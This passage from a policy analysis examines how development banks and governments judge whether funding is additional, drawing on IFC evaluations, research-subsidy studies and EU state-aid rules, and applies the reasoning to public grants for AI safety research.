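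The IFC and most other development banks treat additionality as either present or absent. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development asks staff for stronger evidence in doubtful cases, such as when a borrower could easily raise money elsewhere.

### What the IFC's 96% measures

The evaluators studied 579 IFC investments in middle-income countries, all evaluated between 2011 and 2021. Of these, 96% realised at least one of eight listed forms of additionality, but only 62% earned a successful rating for additionality. The IFC kept its financial promises more often than its others.

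| What the IFC promised | Projects where it promised this | Projects where it delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Loan terms not available on the market | about 70% | 62% |
| Buying shares | 16% | 13% |
| Bringing in other lenders | 12% | 11% |
| Environmental, social and other standards | 68% | 48% |
| Reassurance about political and similar risks | 59% | 39% |
| Knowledge and training | 55% | 32% |

The evaluators say financial additionality is often "realized as soon as the financing is disbursed". For example, if the IFC promises a 13-year loan, it keeps that promise when it pays the loan out. Advice takes longer and is often not delivered. Where the IFC had planned to provide non-financial help through a separate advisory project, that project went ahead in only 57% of cases.

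IFC staff wrote the first assessment of each project, and the World Bank's evaluators checked it. They compared what the IFC had delivered with what it had promised its board. The guidance told them to ask whether the IFC's money was needed, and crowding out other investors was grounds for the lowest rating. But a project mainly had to meet its important commitments and do no harm to earn a satisfactory rating. In their studies of nine countries, the evaluators acknowledged having incomplete information about what financing would have been available without the IFC. They also did not systematically compare its prices with those of other lenders, although some clients said it charged more.

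A rating based on promises can even be the opposite of the correct one. The evaluators judged that one IFC purchase of shares in a South Asian company that later closed had failed to realise its additionality, partly because of weak screening. But a company that fails may be the kind that private investors would have refused to fund, so the investment may have been both fully additional and a bad idea.

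Suppose a development bank makes 100 long loans that no private lender would match, and 70 of the borrowers would otherwise have gone ahead with shorter private loans. The IFC's method would classify all 100 loans as additional, even though only 30 of the projects needed the bank to go ahead. The IFC's 96% is therefore not comparable with the estimate that less than 16% of carbon credits represented real emission cuts. The carbon estimate is based on tonnes of emissions, measured against control groups and other baselines, while the IFC figure is the share of projects that received something distinctive, with no control group.

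### A market in which the right answer is known

Another way to check is to compare countries. If development banks add investment, countries that receive more of their money should have more investment in total. Earlier comparisons found positive effects for some banks but not for others. Carter and two colleagues tested whether this method could work by simulating a market in which they had set the true effect. Carter was then research director at CDC Group, the UK's development bank, which had a stake in the subject, but the three published their code so that others could rerun the simulation.

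Development banks can choose only among the projects that people bring to them. An entrepreneur who wants to build a shoe factory, for example, asks the bank for the money to build it, but does not have to reveal which other lenders are interested.

The simulation has three steps:

1. Each of 90 countries produces 50 possible projects in each of 20 periods. Every project has an expected return, on a scale where private investors accept anything above 2. In the weakest countries about 8% of projects clear that bar, and in the strongest about 92%. Countries can become stronger or weaker over time.
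2. Development banks choose first. They pick projects at random within a certain range of returns until their budget runs out.
3. Private investors fund every remaining project above 2.

If the banks choose only projects above 2, private investors would have funded all of them, so the true effect of each bank-funded project on total investment is 0. The true effect is 1 if the banks choose only projects between 0 and 2, because private investors would have funded none of those. Carter and colleagues ran each version 1,000 times, then estimated the effect with a standard regression, as a researcher who could not see the exact returns would do.

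| True effect of each bank-funded project | Average estimate with no data on project quality | With rough data on quality | With unrealistically good data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.50 | 2.00 | 0.21 |
| 1 | −2.36 | −0.51 | 0.75 |

Without data on quality, banks that added nothing seemed to create 3.5 projects for each one they funded, while banks whose projects all depended on their funding seemed to prevent more than two. The banks that added nothing still scored better when rough data on quality were included.

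Suppose development banks want the same projects as private investors. In a bad year, a country has 10 good projects; the banks fund one and private investors fund nine. In a good year, it has 40; the banks fund four and private investors fund 36. The banks fund three more projects in the good year, and the total rises by 30. A researcher who cannot tell that the country's prospects improved would credit the banks with 10 projects for every one they funded, even though private investors would have funded all 40 without them.

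Now suppose the banks want only projects that are too weak for private investors. In the bad year, private investors fund 10 projects and the banks fund four, for a total of 14. In the good year, many of the weak projects improve enough to attract private money, so private investors fund 40 and the banks find only two, for a total of 42. Because the total rose when the banks did less, they seem to drive investment away, even though every project they funded was additional.

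The usual corrections did not solve the problem. Comparing each country with itself over time gave average estimates of 3.03 and −1.79, because the number of good projects in a country also changes over time. Another method uses changes in a bank's total budget, assuming that they result from politics at home and are unrelated to conditions in the countries receiving the money. It worked when budgets were independent of those conditions and countries' prospects stayed the same. But banks invest more when their favoured countries have more good projects, so their budgets are not fully independent. Even when budgets were independent, the method gave an estimate of 8.43 instead of the true value of 0 if budgets shrank steadily while countries' prospects changed.

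Carter and colleagues also tried data on individual projects. They used the visible characteristics of 1,200 bank-funded projects to predict whether private investors would have funded them, and counted a project as additional if the predicted chance was below 50%. By that standard 73% were additional, though none actually were. The banks had chosen first and taken most of the projects in their range, so private investors seemed uninterested in projects of that kind.

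Random allocation would remove these biases, but the average deal at European development banks was just under $9 million. Carter and colleagues thought it very unlikely that anyone would invest that much at random, especially after paying to negotiate the deal.

The simulation shows how badly these methods can fail, but it doesn't measure the additionality of real banks. The direction of the error depends on how banks choose projects, which outsiders rarely know in detail. The model also assumes private investors have enough money for every good project. If their money were scarce, an investor who lost one deal to a development bank could fund another. The first deal would have no recipient additionality, because the company would have got its money anyway, yet total investment would still rise. Carter and colleagues thought a shortage of good projects was a more common problem than a shortage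 of private money.

### A 60 to 80% chance

Carter and colleagues propose that banks estimate the probability that each investment is additional, such as 60 to 80%, instead of declaring it additional or not. Before examining a deal, staff would write down what would make additionality more or less likely and how much weight to give each clue. This is a form of process tracing, a theory-based method. The evidence Carter and colleagues would accept is circumstantial, and they acknowledge most of its weaknesses.

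| Evidence | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| The project differs greatly from private investments in the same market | Development banks may have taken all such projects before private investors could |
| Market data show that private lenders do not offer similar terms | The borrower might have accepted other terms |
| People with long experience of the market think private investors would have refused | Those who know the deal best may be the bank's own staff, whose pay can depend on closing it |
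| The entrepreneur describes the search for money | Entrepreneurs may overrate their appeal to investors, or give the answer they think evaluators want |
| Private investors say whether they would have backed the project | Once a project has succeeded, they may claim they would have |

Some clues should change the estimate far more than others. Suppose a bank starts at 50%, and the company produces refusals from two private lenders. If 60% of companies that need the bank could do this, but only 20% of those that do not, the probability rises to 75%, by the same arithmetic as for an imperfect offset test:

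(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75

Now suppose the company merely signs a statement that it could not go ahead without the bank. If 95% of companies that need the bank would sign, and so would 90% of those that don't, the signature raises the probability that the company needs the bank only from 50% to 51%.

The bank can then use the probability to decide what to fund:

expected benefit = benefit either way + (probability of additionality × benefit only if additional)

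The "benefit either way" comes from what the bank does differently from a private investor, such as insisting on safer working conditions. The other benefit, such as new jobs, counts only if the project is additional, meaning that nobody else would have financed it. Suppose factory A has a 90% chance of being additional, with jobs worth $10 million and safer conditions worth $1 million. Its expected benefit is 90% of $10 million plus $1 million, or $10 million. Factory B has only a 40% chance, but its jobs are worth $30 million and its safer conditions $2 million, so its expected benefit is $14 million. A rule that accepted only projects that were probably additional would accept A and reject B, even though B has the higher expected benefit.

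A percentage estimate of additionality can still be wrong, and staff who want a deal approved can inflate it as easily as they can tick a box. The bank also can't directly check whether its 70% estimates are right 70% of the time, because it never observes what would have happened without its investment. In 2021 Carter and colleagues knew of four development banks that rated expected additionality on a scale.

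### What the banks publish

*Making additionality count* (Remande-Guyard, 2025), a review for the campaign group Publish What You Fund, examined what 14 national development banks told the OECD about their 2023 investments. To count as aid, an investment must have either financial additionality or non-financial additionality, which the OECD calls "value additionality". It must also be intended to bring a development benefit that would not have occurred otherwise. Banks pick from standard labels and add short explanations.

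Four of the banks provided the required information, five provided some of it and three provided none. The Spanish and US banks' positions were unclear from how they had reported their investments. Among the first four, Canada's FinDev still gave no label for 14.5% of its investments, and Norway's Norfund gave none for 16.9%.

The labels that banks did supply were often the same for every deal. Sweden's Swedfund labelled all 14 of its investments as reaching "underserved geographies", and Austria's development bank labelled all 27 of its investments as offering terms unavailable on the market. A label based on location cannot show that a particular company there was unable to raise private money. The labels may still all be accurate, since a bank may work only in places that private investors avoid. British International Investment, as CDC Group is now called, used codes not on the OECD's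 list, and one of its explanations stopped mid-sentence, after "Capital is not offered in".

Remande-Guyard assessed what the banks disclosed, not whether their claims were true. Some banks gave better explanations elsewhere. Swedfund's website, for example, gave reasons specific to each investment. The review also covered a transition period when governments could still follow older rules. According to the OECD's *Methodological notes*, the aid figures for 2023 and 2024 mix the old and new systems.

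The current rules appear in the OECD's *Converged Statistical Reporting Directives for the Creditor Reporting System (CRS)* (2026), which member governments approved in May 2026. The document calls members' earlier reporting on additionality "incomplete and unconvincing". Governments must now label every investment and state its development aim. They must fill in the separate explanation of additionality only if they claim no financial additionality or choose the label "other". For other investments, a general description or supporting documents can be enough.

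OECD staff check the claims against other project information and can ask for more. Starting with 2025 investments, which governments report in 2026, the staff can deduct an investment from a country's aid total, subject to some conditions, if the government supplies neither the missing information nor a good reason for the gap within three months of a request. This gives governments a strong reason to complete the forms. But the OECD defines demonstrating additionality as giving full details of the government's own assessment, so a thorough explanation can pass even if the assessment is wrong. The OECD expected to produce its first regular report on these investments in 2026, and members will review the definition of additionality in 2030.

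### Judging an AI safety grant

A government that funds AI safety research also chooses among proposals it receives, often without knowing who else might fund them. Simple comparisons between funded and unfunded companies could mislead it in the same two directions. A company growing more worried about its models may both apply for more grants and spend more of its own money on safety, which would make the grants look more effective than they are. If the government deliberately funds subjects that developers neglect, the grants may look useless because those subjects get the least other work.

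An applicant's claim that it needs the money is weak evidence. Evidence that is harder to produce after the fact includes an old budget that left the project out, a rejection from another funder, and a low bid in a reverse auction, where applicants compete by asking for less money.

As with deadweight, the government needs to know only whether the chance that its funding made the difference is above or below the break-even point. Suppose the £1 million university grant produces a public test that is worth £0.4 million even if a developer would have built the same test for its own use, and £2 million more if nobody else would have built it. The grant breaks even when the chance that nobody else would have built the test is 30%, because 0.4 + 0.3 × 2 = 1. If officials think the chance is between 40 and 70%, they should fund the work. If they think it is between 10 and 50%, better evidence could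 change the decision, so it would be worth asking developers in confidence what they are already building.

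## Do research subsidies make companies do more research?

Research subsidies for companies are the closest precedent for AI safety grants, because in both cases the government pays a company or laboratory for research whose results are uncertain and often useful to others. *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* (David, Hall and Toole, 1999) reviewed 35 years of statistical work on whether public money adds to companies' own research spending or replaces it. The thirty or so studies suggested, on balance, that it adds to this spending, but the reviewers considered the findings ambivalent overall. They also criticized researchers for not making clear what experiment their comparisons were supposed to imitate.

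Consider a £100,000 grant to a company that would otherwise spend £1 million of its own money on research.

| | Company's own spending | Total research spending | Added per £1 of grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No grant | £1,000,000 | £1,000,000 | |
| Full crowding out | £900,000 | £1,000,000 | £0 |
| Partial crowding out | £950,000 | £1,050,000 | £0.50 |
| No change in own spending | £1,000,000 | £1,100,000 | £1 |
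| Crowding in | £1,050,000 | £1,150,000 | £1.50 |

Economists in this field often use "additionality" only for crowding in, where a grant leads a company to spend more of its own money on research. But if a company receives a £100,000 grant and keeps its own spending at £1 million, the grant still pays for £100,000 of research that would not otherwise have happened.

### Companies that do more research win more grants

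Selection is a particular problem here because companies that already do a lot of research have more ideas to propose and more experienced people to write the application. Wallsten (2000), in *The Effects of Government-Industry R&D Programs on Private R&D*, studied the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme, through which US government agencies fund research at small companies. He estimated several equations together to separate the effect of grants on research from the effect of research on winning grants.

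Companies with more employees and more research won more grants. After accounting for this, Wallsten found that the grants had no effect on employment and that each grant dollar replaced a dollar the company would otherwise have spent on research. The companies were young but publicly traded, so they had a source of money that most start-ups lack.

An estimate like this is reliable only if the equations include every important factor that affects both grants and research. David and colleagues had warned that hidden influences, such as a sudden improvement in a company's prospects, could distort many of the studies they reviewed.

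### Near-winners and near-losers

Regression discontinuity avoids much of this problem by comparing applicants just above and just below a funding cut-off. For example, a programme might score applicants out of 100 and fund everyone with at least 70. A company that scores 90 is probably stronger than one that scores 50, but companies that score 69 and 71 are likely to be very similar. A slightly more generous reviewer could have reversed their positions. If later research spending jumps at 70, while the companies' other characteristics change only gradually with the score, the grant probably caused the jump.

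Few applicants score almost exactly 70, so researchers also use those further away to estimate what happens at the cut-off. In the simplest version, they fit this equation:

later research = *a* + *b* × (score − 70) + effect × funded

Here "funded" is 1 for winners and 0 for everyone else, *a* is the research that a company at the cut-off would do without a grant, and *b* is the extra research that goes with each extra point.

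Suppose *a* is £500,000, *b* is £10,000 and the effect of the grant is £80,000. If the losers score 55 on average, they spend an average of £350,000. If the winners score 80 on average, they spend an average of £680,000. Of the £330,000 difference, £80,000 comes from the grant and £250,000 is associated with the winners' 25 extra points, so simply comparing the two averages would overstate the grant's effect.

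The method fails if officials can lift a favoured company just over the cut-off, or if something else changes there, such as eligibility for a second subsidy. Researchers look for such problems by checking whether companies on either side had similar ages, sizes and earlier patents. Even when the method works, the result applies to companies near the cut-off and may not hold for the highest scorers, who might have found the money elsewhere. It is still the right figure for a funder deciding whether to support a few more projects or a few fewer.

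### Small grants to energy start-ups

In *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*, Howell (2014) applied this method to the US Department of Energy's share of the SBIR programme. The department gave her confidential records of 7,436 companies that had applied since 1983, with rankings from 1995 onwards.

Each competition covered a narrow subject, such as solar-powered desalination, and attracted about ten applicants. Officials ranked them with the help of outside experts and sent the list to a separate office, which decided how many to fund (1.7 on average). Because the officials did not know the cut-off when they ranked the companies, they could not put a favourite just above it. Howell also found that companies on either side of the cut-off were similar before the award.

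Winners of the first-stage grant, known as Phase 1, received $150,000 for about nine months of work to show that their technology was feasible.

| | Without a grant | With a grant |
|---|---|---|
| Later raised venture capital | 10% | 19% |
| Earned revenue | 52% | 63% |

The grants also led to three times more patents within three years. More than two-thirds of the effect on venture capital appeared within two years. This effect was largest for the youngest companies and shrank steadily with company age. It was larger when venture capital was scarce, and in new markets such as solar and wind than in coal and natural gas.

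Howell (2019) linked applicants to census records in a later evaluation, *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*. Companies that won a Phase 1 grant had about 19% more employees, 15% more revenue and 11% higher wages than they would have had without it. The grant also raised their patent count, weighted by citations from later patents, by about 250%. This effect fell by 20% for each SBIR award a company had already won.

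Larger grants added far fewer weighted patents per dollar. Phase 1 grants added roughly 30 to an average weighted patent count of 12, or one for every $5,000 at the 2013 grant size. Phase 2 grants of up to $1 million, which only Phase 1 winners could seek, doubled an average count of 20, adding one for every $50,000. Phase 2 grants had no statistically significant effect on employment, revenue or wages. Too few companies competed for them to allow a regression discontinuity, so Howell compared all winners with all losers. If the losers were weaker companies, this comparison overstated the grants' effect.

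Howell concluded that Phase 1 grants most likely attracted investors by paying for prototypes, which let companies show that their technology did what they claimed. Investors probably weren't responding to the award as a sign of quality. Among companies with the same award status, a higher rank did not predict better results, so a rational investor would have learned nothing useful from the government's choice. Extra cash alone also seems an unlikely explanation, because Phase 2 grants should then have had at least as large an effect per dollar, and they did not.

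Oscilla Power, a Seattle company developing a device to generate electricity from ocean waves, won a Phase 1 grant in May 2011 to test its design. That November it raised $1.6 million from venture investors. Its chief executive told Howell that the testing had helped the company raise the money, but that investors had not seen the award itself as a seal of approval.

These results show recipient additionality, but not whether energy start-ups as a whole attracted more money, because investors who backed a winner might otherwise have backed another energy company. Howell found no sign that winners harmed the losing applicants, which makes such a shift less likely among applicants, but companies outside the programme may still have lost investment. She also could not see how the companies used their grants, so some may have cut other research, as Wallsten found. But if they had all used the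 grants to replace their own spending on the same research, the jump in patents would be hard to explain.

### What the averages hide

Dimos and Pugh (2016), in *The effectiveness of R&D subsidies*, combined 52 studies of companies published since 2000. They used meta-regression, which treats each estimate as a data point, to examine how the estimates vary with method and sample. They also corrected for publication bias, the tendency for striking or welcome results to be published more often than dull ones. After these corrections, they rejected crowding out but found no evidence of substantial additionality. On average, companies seem to have spent the subsidy on research without adding much money of their own.

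Fornaro (2026) was more optimistic in *The impact of R&D policies*, a Finnish review of about 20 years of studies. He concluded that public support generally leads companies to spend more of their own money on research, but was less certain about its effects on innovation and productivity. In one Finnish study he reviewed, which he had co-written, subsidised companies increased their research spending and staff but did not become significantly more productive.

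Fornaro summarised the studies without pooling their estimates or correcting them for publication bias. Business Finland, which awards research subsidies itself, funded the project. But some of the newer studies use better comparisons. Einiö, for example, used EU rules that gave more research money to thinly populated Finnish regions. Population density does not depend on a company's research plans, so the resulting differences in funding were closer to random. He found that subsidies increased companies' own research spending.

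Part of the disagreement may come from averaging companies that respond in opposite ways. Bajgar and Srholec (2025), in *Crowding in or crowding out?*, used regression discontinuity to study a major Czech subsidy programme. In small and medium-sized companies, each unit of subsidy was associated with about 2.3 units of additional research spending. In large companies, the subsidies crowded out private research money. Bajgar and Srholec found that differences in access to finance were an important reason for this contrast.

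The average effect of a subsidy can change with the mix of recipients, even if each company responds to subsidies as it did before. Suppose each £1 of subsidy adds £2.30 of research at a small company but only £0.50 at a large one. The average is £1.94 if small companies receive 80% of the money and £0.86 if they receive 20%.

IDEA's *Are Subsidies to Business R&D Effective?* (2023), an earlier report on the Czech programme, reports that large companies shifted spending from running costs, such as staff and materials, to capital items, then reversed the shift after the subsidy ended.

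The small Czech companies kept their spending higher after their projects ended, possibly because the same agency gave them further subsidies. Their sales rose for a time, but Bajgar and Srholec found no increase in patents, employment, or longer-term sales and productivity, so the 2.3 units of extra spending did not produce a comparable increase in measured results. Borgomeo, Koenig and Miotto (2025), in *The Long-Run Effects of R&D Subsidies on High-Tech Start-Ups*, also found that Italian subsidies raised investment without increasing patents. Howell's patent results may therefore not apply to other programmes.

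### Grants on top of tax relief

British companies can receive a grant from Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, and tax relief on their research at the same time. Pless (2019), in *Are “Complementary Policies” Substitutes?*, studied how the two interact. Innovate UK paid 70% of the cost of an industrial research project for companies with fewer than 50 employees and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets, and 60% for companies just above that threshold. Pless compared companies on either side of the threshold before and after the government made tax relief more generous.

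The extra ten percentage points of grant had no effect on small companies' research spending by itself, but more than doubled it when combined with much more generous tax relief. The number of research staff rose too, so the companies had not merely relabelled other costs or paid higher salaries. Among larger companies, higher tax relief halved the effect of grants. The version Pless later published in the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy* reports the same contrast, with the strongest effects in companies that appeared short of money.

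Two subsidies can work better together when a project has a large minimum cost. Say a small company needs a £1 million laboratory and can raise £400,000. Neither a £300,000 grant nor £300,000 of tax relief would be enough alone, but with both it can build. A larger company that could already afford the laboratory would have built it anyway, so either subsidy would only save it money. Pless found that the combination particularly increased small companies' spending on machinery, land and buildings, which fits this explanation.

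Studies using other methods also find weaker effects at bigger companies. In *Information Asymmetry and Risk Aversion*, Ugur (2021) found positive effects in small and young firms but no significant effect in larger and older firms or in firms closer to the research frontier of their industry. In *Tax Incentives for Research and Development*, Rao and Simcoe (2026) report growing evidence that small companies respond more to research tax relief, although large multinationals receive most of the money.

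### When money is the binding constraint

Companies find it harder to borrow for research than for a building. Czarnitzki (2023), in *Guidebook for conducting counterfactual impact evaluations of State aid schemes*, points out that outsiders cannot easily judge a project's prospects and that a lender cannot recover wages already paid to researchers. Wages and other running costs made up 93% of company research spending in Germany in 2019. Young companies also lack a financial record to show lenders. Money is often the binding constraint for these companies, meaning that having more of it would change what they do.

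Take three research projects that each cost £1 million.

| Project | Value to the company | Company with only £1m available | Company with ample money |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £1.5m | Does it | Does it |
| B | £1.2m | Cannot afford it | Does it |
| C | £0.8m | Does not do it | Does not do it |

If a government pays the full cost of project A, the company with only £1 million can spend its own money on project B, which doubles its research. A grant can therefore make possible a different project from the one it pays for. The company with ample money would have done both projects anyway, so the grant only saves it £1 million.

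A grant for project C could change what the richer company does. The company would lose £200,000 by doing C without funding, so a grant slightly above that amount would make the project worthwhile and add £1 million of research. Czarnitzki describes this kind of subsidy, just enough to make a project profitable, as optimal. It makes sense for society if C also produces large benefits for other people. But the company would rather seek funding for A, and a panel looking for strong proposals might well choose A.

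Fungibility can therefore lead the poorer company to do more research, but not necessarily more safety research. If A is a safety study and B is a commercial product, the extra research is on the product.

Skilled researchers may also be scarcer than money. If so, a 10% larger budget might only raise their salaries by 10%, leaving the amount of research unchanged. Fornaro describes a study of OECD countries in which subsidies raised total research spending by more than research employment, which may mean that wages rose. Pless's check on staff numbers helps rule this out for the small British companies, but many other studies count only spending.

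Perceived risk can also matter. Ugur found that subsidies had insignificant or negligible effects during economic crises and on basic research, which seeks general knowledge rather than a particular product. He suggests that companies see these investments as too risky even when the state pays part of the cost. Howell, however, found that energy grants did more when investors were cautious. Her study covered small companies trying to prove a particular technology, while Ugur's results covered a much broader range. A partial subsidy may not be enough to get companies to do safety research that is unlikely to lead to a product.

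### The European Union's incentive effect

EU law generally prohibits state subsidies to companies because they can distort competition, but it allows exceptions, including for research. The European Commission adopted the current framework for research subsidies on 19 October 2022. The EFTA Surveillance Authority (2022) published the full text when it adopted the same rules for Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.

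Under the framework, the Commission approves aid only if it has an incentive effect, which amounts to recipient additionality. Aid may not cover costs the company would bear anyway or compensate it for normal business risk.

A company must apply before it starts work on the project, although it may already have done a feasibility study. In its application, it must describe the project, including its location, dates and eligible costs, and state how much public support it needs. The timing rule excludes companies that seek money for work already under way, but not those that have firmly decided to do the work and wait to start until they have applied. The offset programmes' notice rule had the same weakness.

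Some awards need the Commission's individual approval, usually because they are large. For these, the government must provide clear evidence that the aid affected the company's decision, including a description of what would probably have happened without it. The company may show that it would have done nothing, or that it was seriously considering a different project, perhaps outside the EU. The Commission encourages governments to use board papers, internal business plans, risk assessments, and forecasts prepared for investment committees or banks as evidence. Companies of any size can face this requirement, but large companies are more likely to face it when they seek large sums.

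The evidence also limits how much aid the government can give. Suppose a battery maker's board papers show that it can either improve an existing battery, for an expected profit of €8 million in today's money, or develop a new type, for €5 million. The government wants the new type because other companies could learn from it. Aid of €3 million would make up the difference. Anything more would exceed the net extra cost and fail the Commission's test.

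The Commission can compare the company's forecasts and required rate of return with figures from its industry. If companies already do similar projects on market terms, the Commission presumes that the market is working and asks for more evidence that aid is needed. These checks resemble the investment and common practice tests for carbon offsets, and in both cases companies know more than the people checking them. But a forecast that a company gave its bank before it thought of applying is harder to slant than one written for the application. Such documents could have exposed the carbon project owners who gave their lenders different figures.

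Internal documents are less useful when executives expect officials to read them, because a board can record doubts about a project it fully intends to approve. Planning papers can show what managers expected at the time but not what they would have done if the application had failed. Czarnitzki argues that evaluators should therefore measure the results of aid schemes after approval, using comparisons such as regression discontinuity.

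### A start-up, a university team and a frontier developer

A small AI safety start-up is most like the companies for which grants made the largest difference. If it has no product and cannot convince investors that its testing method works, a modest grant for a prototype could let it do research that it would otherwise postpone or abandon. Howell's findings support giving small early grants rather than large later ones, and funding new applicants rather than regular winners. But a young company that has just raised more from investors than it can sensibly spend is closer to the company with ample money in the example.

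The company studies are only an indirect guide to university teams. A team that has no sales and pays its researchers from grants is probably limited mainly by money, so recipient additionality should be high. But another funder might have paid for the same project, and comparing winning and losing teams could miss any displacement of other safety work.

Frontier developers can raise very large sums from private investors, so they are the least likely to need public money. The Czech and British results suggest that a general safety grant would mostly replace money they would have spent anyway. None of those studies covered a frontier AI developer, and the companies classed as large may have been far smaller. But greater size would probably make the problem worse, since a £1 million grant is a trivial part of a frontier developer's budget.

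A frontier developer's managers may reject safety work that would help the public more than the company, and a grant could make that work worth doing. The funder would need to know which projects they had rejected and why. Innovate UK asks applicants what they would do without a grant, but the developer's planning papers from before the programme opened would be stronger evidence than an answer on a form. If the papers show that a project was rejected because the company lacked specialised staff or computing capacity, money alone may not get it done.

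## What safety work do AI developers do without public money?

A developer's planning documents would show which safety projects it already intends to fund with its own money. Governments rarely see those documents, so they have to estimate the developer's plans from its incentives, published research and recent conduct.

### Why developers pay for safety

Much safety work also makes a model easier to sell. A business will hesitate to give an AI agent access to its accounts if the agent may ignore instructions, and it can't rely on a chatbot that invents facts. Developers therefore pay for alignment research, which aims to make models behave as intended. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) credits this research with helping to bring Anthropic's and OpenAI's products to prominence.

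Developers also want to avoid lawsuits. Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, has faced claims that its bots encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. Such cases do not always make other companies more careful. Strauss and colleagues point out that Meta later allowed its bots to take part in explicit romantic role-play. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that AI companies should be liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, but that liability alone will not ensure safety. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes and agrees with this argument in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). A company can lose no more than it owns, so the threat of damages gives it too little reason to prevent a disaster that would cost society far more.

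Employees have some power too, because skilled researchers are scarce and many of them care about safety. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. He says rivals usually take more interest in a practice after hearing this from a few candidates. Mowshowitz worries that candidates may praise a practice just to fit in, which would mislead rivals about how much it matters. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) reports that OpenAI employees sided politically with Anthropic over their own leadership. But not everyone joins a developer for its principles. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) lists people hoping to gain from the company's stock market listing alongside its true believers.

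Anthropic also has a legal duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly, according to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) it filed before selling shares to the public. This duty does not require the company to spend a minimum amount on safety.

### When outside work replaces a company's own

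If commercial incentives decide how much a company spends on safety, public funding may replace some of that spending. Such a company would spend on safety until another pound spent there earned no more than another pound spent on making its models more capable. If a university then did safety work that the company would have paid for, further safety spending would be worth less to the company, and it would move money to capabilities.

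Suppose that the last pound spent on safety earns a developer 120 ÷ *s* pounds, where *s* is the amount of useful safety work available to it, in millions of pounds, whoever paid for it. The last pound spent on capabilities earns £1.20. The developer stops adding to safety when the two are equal:

120 ÷ *s* = 1.20, so *s* = 100

| What changes | Company's safety spending | All safety work |
|---|---|---|
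| Nothing | £100m | £100m |
| Government funds £10m of work that the company can use in place of its own | £90m | £100m |
| Government funds £10m of work with no commercial use | £100m | £110m |
| An accident raises the return on safety by half | £150m | £150m |
| A fiercer race raises the return on capabilities by a quarter | £80m | £80m |

In the second row, the work may be entirely new for the university, so the grant has recipient additionality. But it has no system additionality, and it has in effect paid for £10 million of capabilities work. Many real projects would fall between the second and third rows. If 30% of the funded work replaces the company's own, the company cuts £3 million and total safety work rises by £7 million.

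By the same reasoning, a researcher who takes a safety job that a company would have filled anyway adds only the difference between their work and the next-best candidate's. That difference may be large if the researcher cares about dangers that the company would otherwise treat as public relations.

A related argument is that visible incidents alarm the public and lead companies and governments to put more effort into safety, which reduces the number of incidents until both alarm and effort fade. Even work that no company would have done might therefore lose some of its effect over time, because preventing incidents reduces the pressure for more safety work. But safety effort can adjust slowly and unevenly, and a problem may stay hidden until it is serious. A funder who held back, hoping an incident would serve as a warning, could not ensure that it would be small enough to learn from.

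People who make these arguments accept that some safety work is an exception. A company has little commercial reason to pay for methods of verifying an international AI treaty, or for ambitious alignment research that may be useful only for much more powerful models. Public money for such work would probably replace little private spending. Some companies may also spend more on preventing extreme risks than their profits justify.

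### How well the assumptions hold

The replacement argument is based on reasoning about incentives, not on companies' accounts. For example, it assumes that managers choose between different kinds of spending by comparing their returns. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* explains why they may not. A developer that shares the public's concerns but faces strong competition will look for the measures that reduce risk most at a given cost. A developer acting to satisfy regulators, staff or the public will choose whatever satisfies them, which may do much less for safety. Such a company might keep its own showy project and ignore a better one from a university. Public funding for the university's project would then replace no private work, but it would not improve the company's models either.

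Outside work can also make a company's own safety work more productive, rather than replace it as the argument assumes. If a university publishes a test that lets each company engineer find twice as many faults, hiring another engineer becomes more worthwhile. Redwood Research makes a similar point about techniques that provide more safety for the same loss of usefulness. It also thinks a few people inside AI companies, using techniques that require few resources, could be an important source of risk reduction.

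A developer that saves money on safety does not necessarily spend all of it on capabilities. A specialist whose project is no longer needed may work on another safety project instead, at least until the company next changes its hiring plans.

Finally, each company's choice depends on what its rivals do. University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a mathematical model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn. In their model, when more companies join the race, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed and a smaller share into safety. If one company convincingly commits to moving more cautiously, its rivals slow down too. A government-backed project that puts safety first could have a similar effect. When there are only a few competitors, giving them more resources can increase safety, because they have enough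 to pursue both aims. These are predictions from a model, but they show how public support could increase private safety work instead of replacing it.

Public funding is most likely to replace a company's own safety work when that work would help sell its current products and the company could easily use an outsider's results.

### What companies study and what they leave to others

Published research gives some idea of which safety subjects developers work on. Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI (systems that produce text or images), published from January 2020 to March 2025 by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six leading US universities. They used an AI model to help identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. When a paper had authors at several institutions, they divided the credit proportionally. On that basis, safety and reliability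 made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'.

The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Universities gave much more attention to bias. Strauss and colleagues looked for work on particular risks and settings by searching titles and abstracts for keywords.

| Subject | University papers | Company papers | University papers per company paper |
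|---|---|---|---|
| All generative AI | 3,578 | 1,527 | 2.3 |
| Factual and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 1.2 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 16 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 4.0 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 5.9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 6.6 |

Companies came closest to publishing as much as the universities on factual and coding errors, which paying customers quickly notice. They published much less on misinformation, which mostly harms people other than their customers. This pattern fits the commercial argument, although the numbers are small. None of the papers on persuasion and similar behaviour covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

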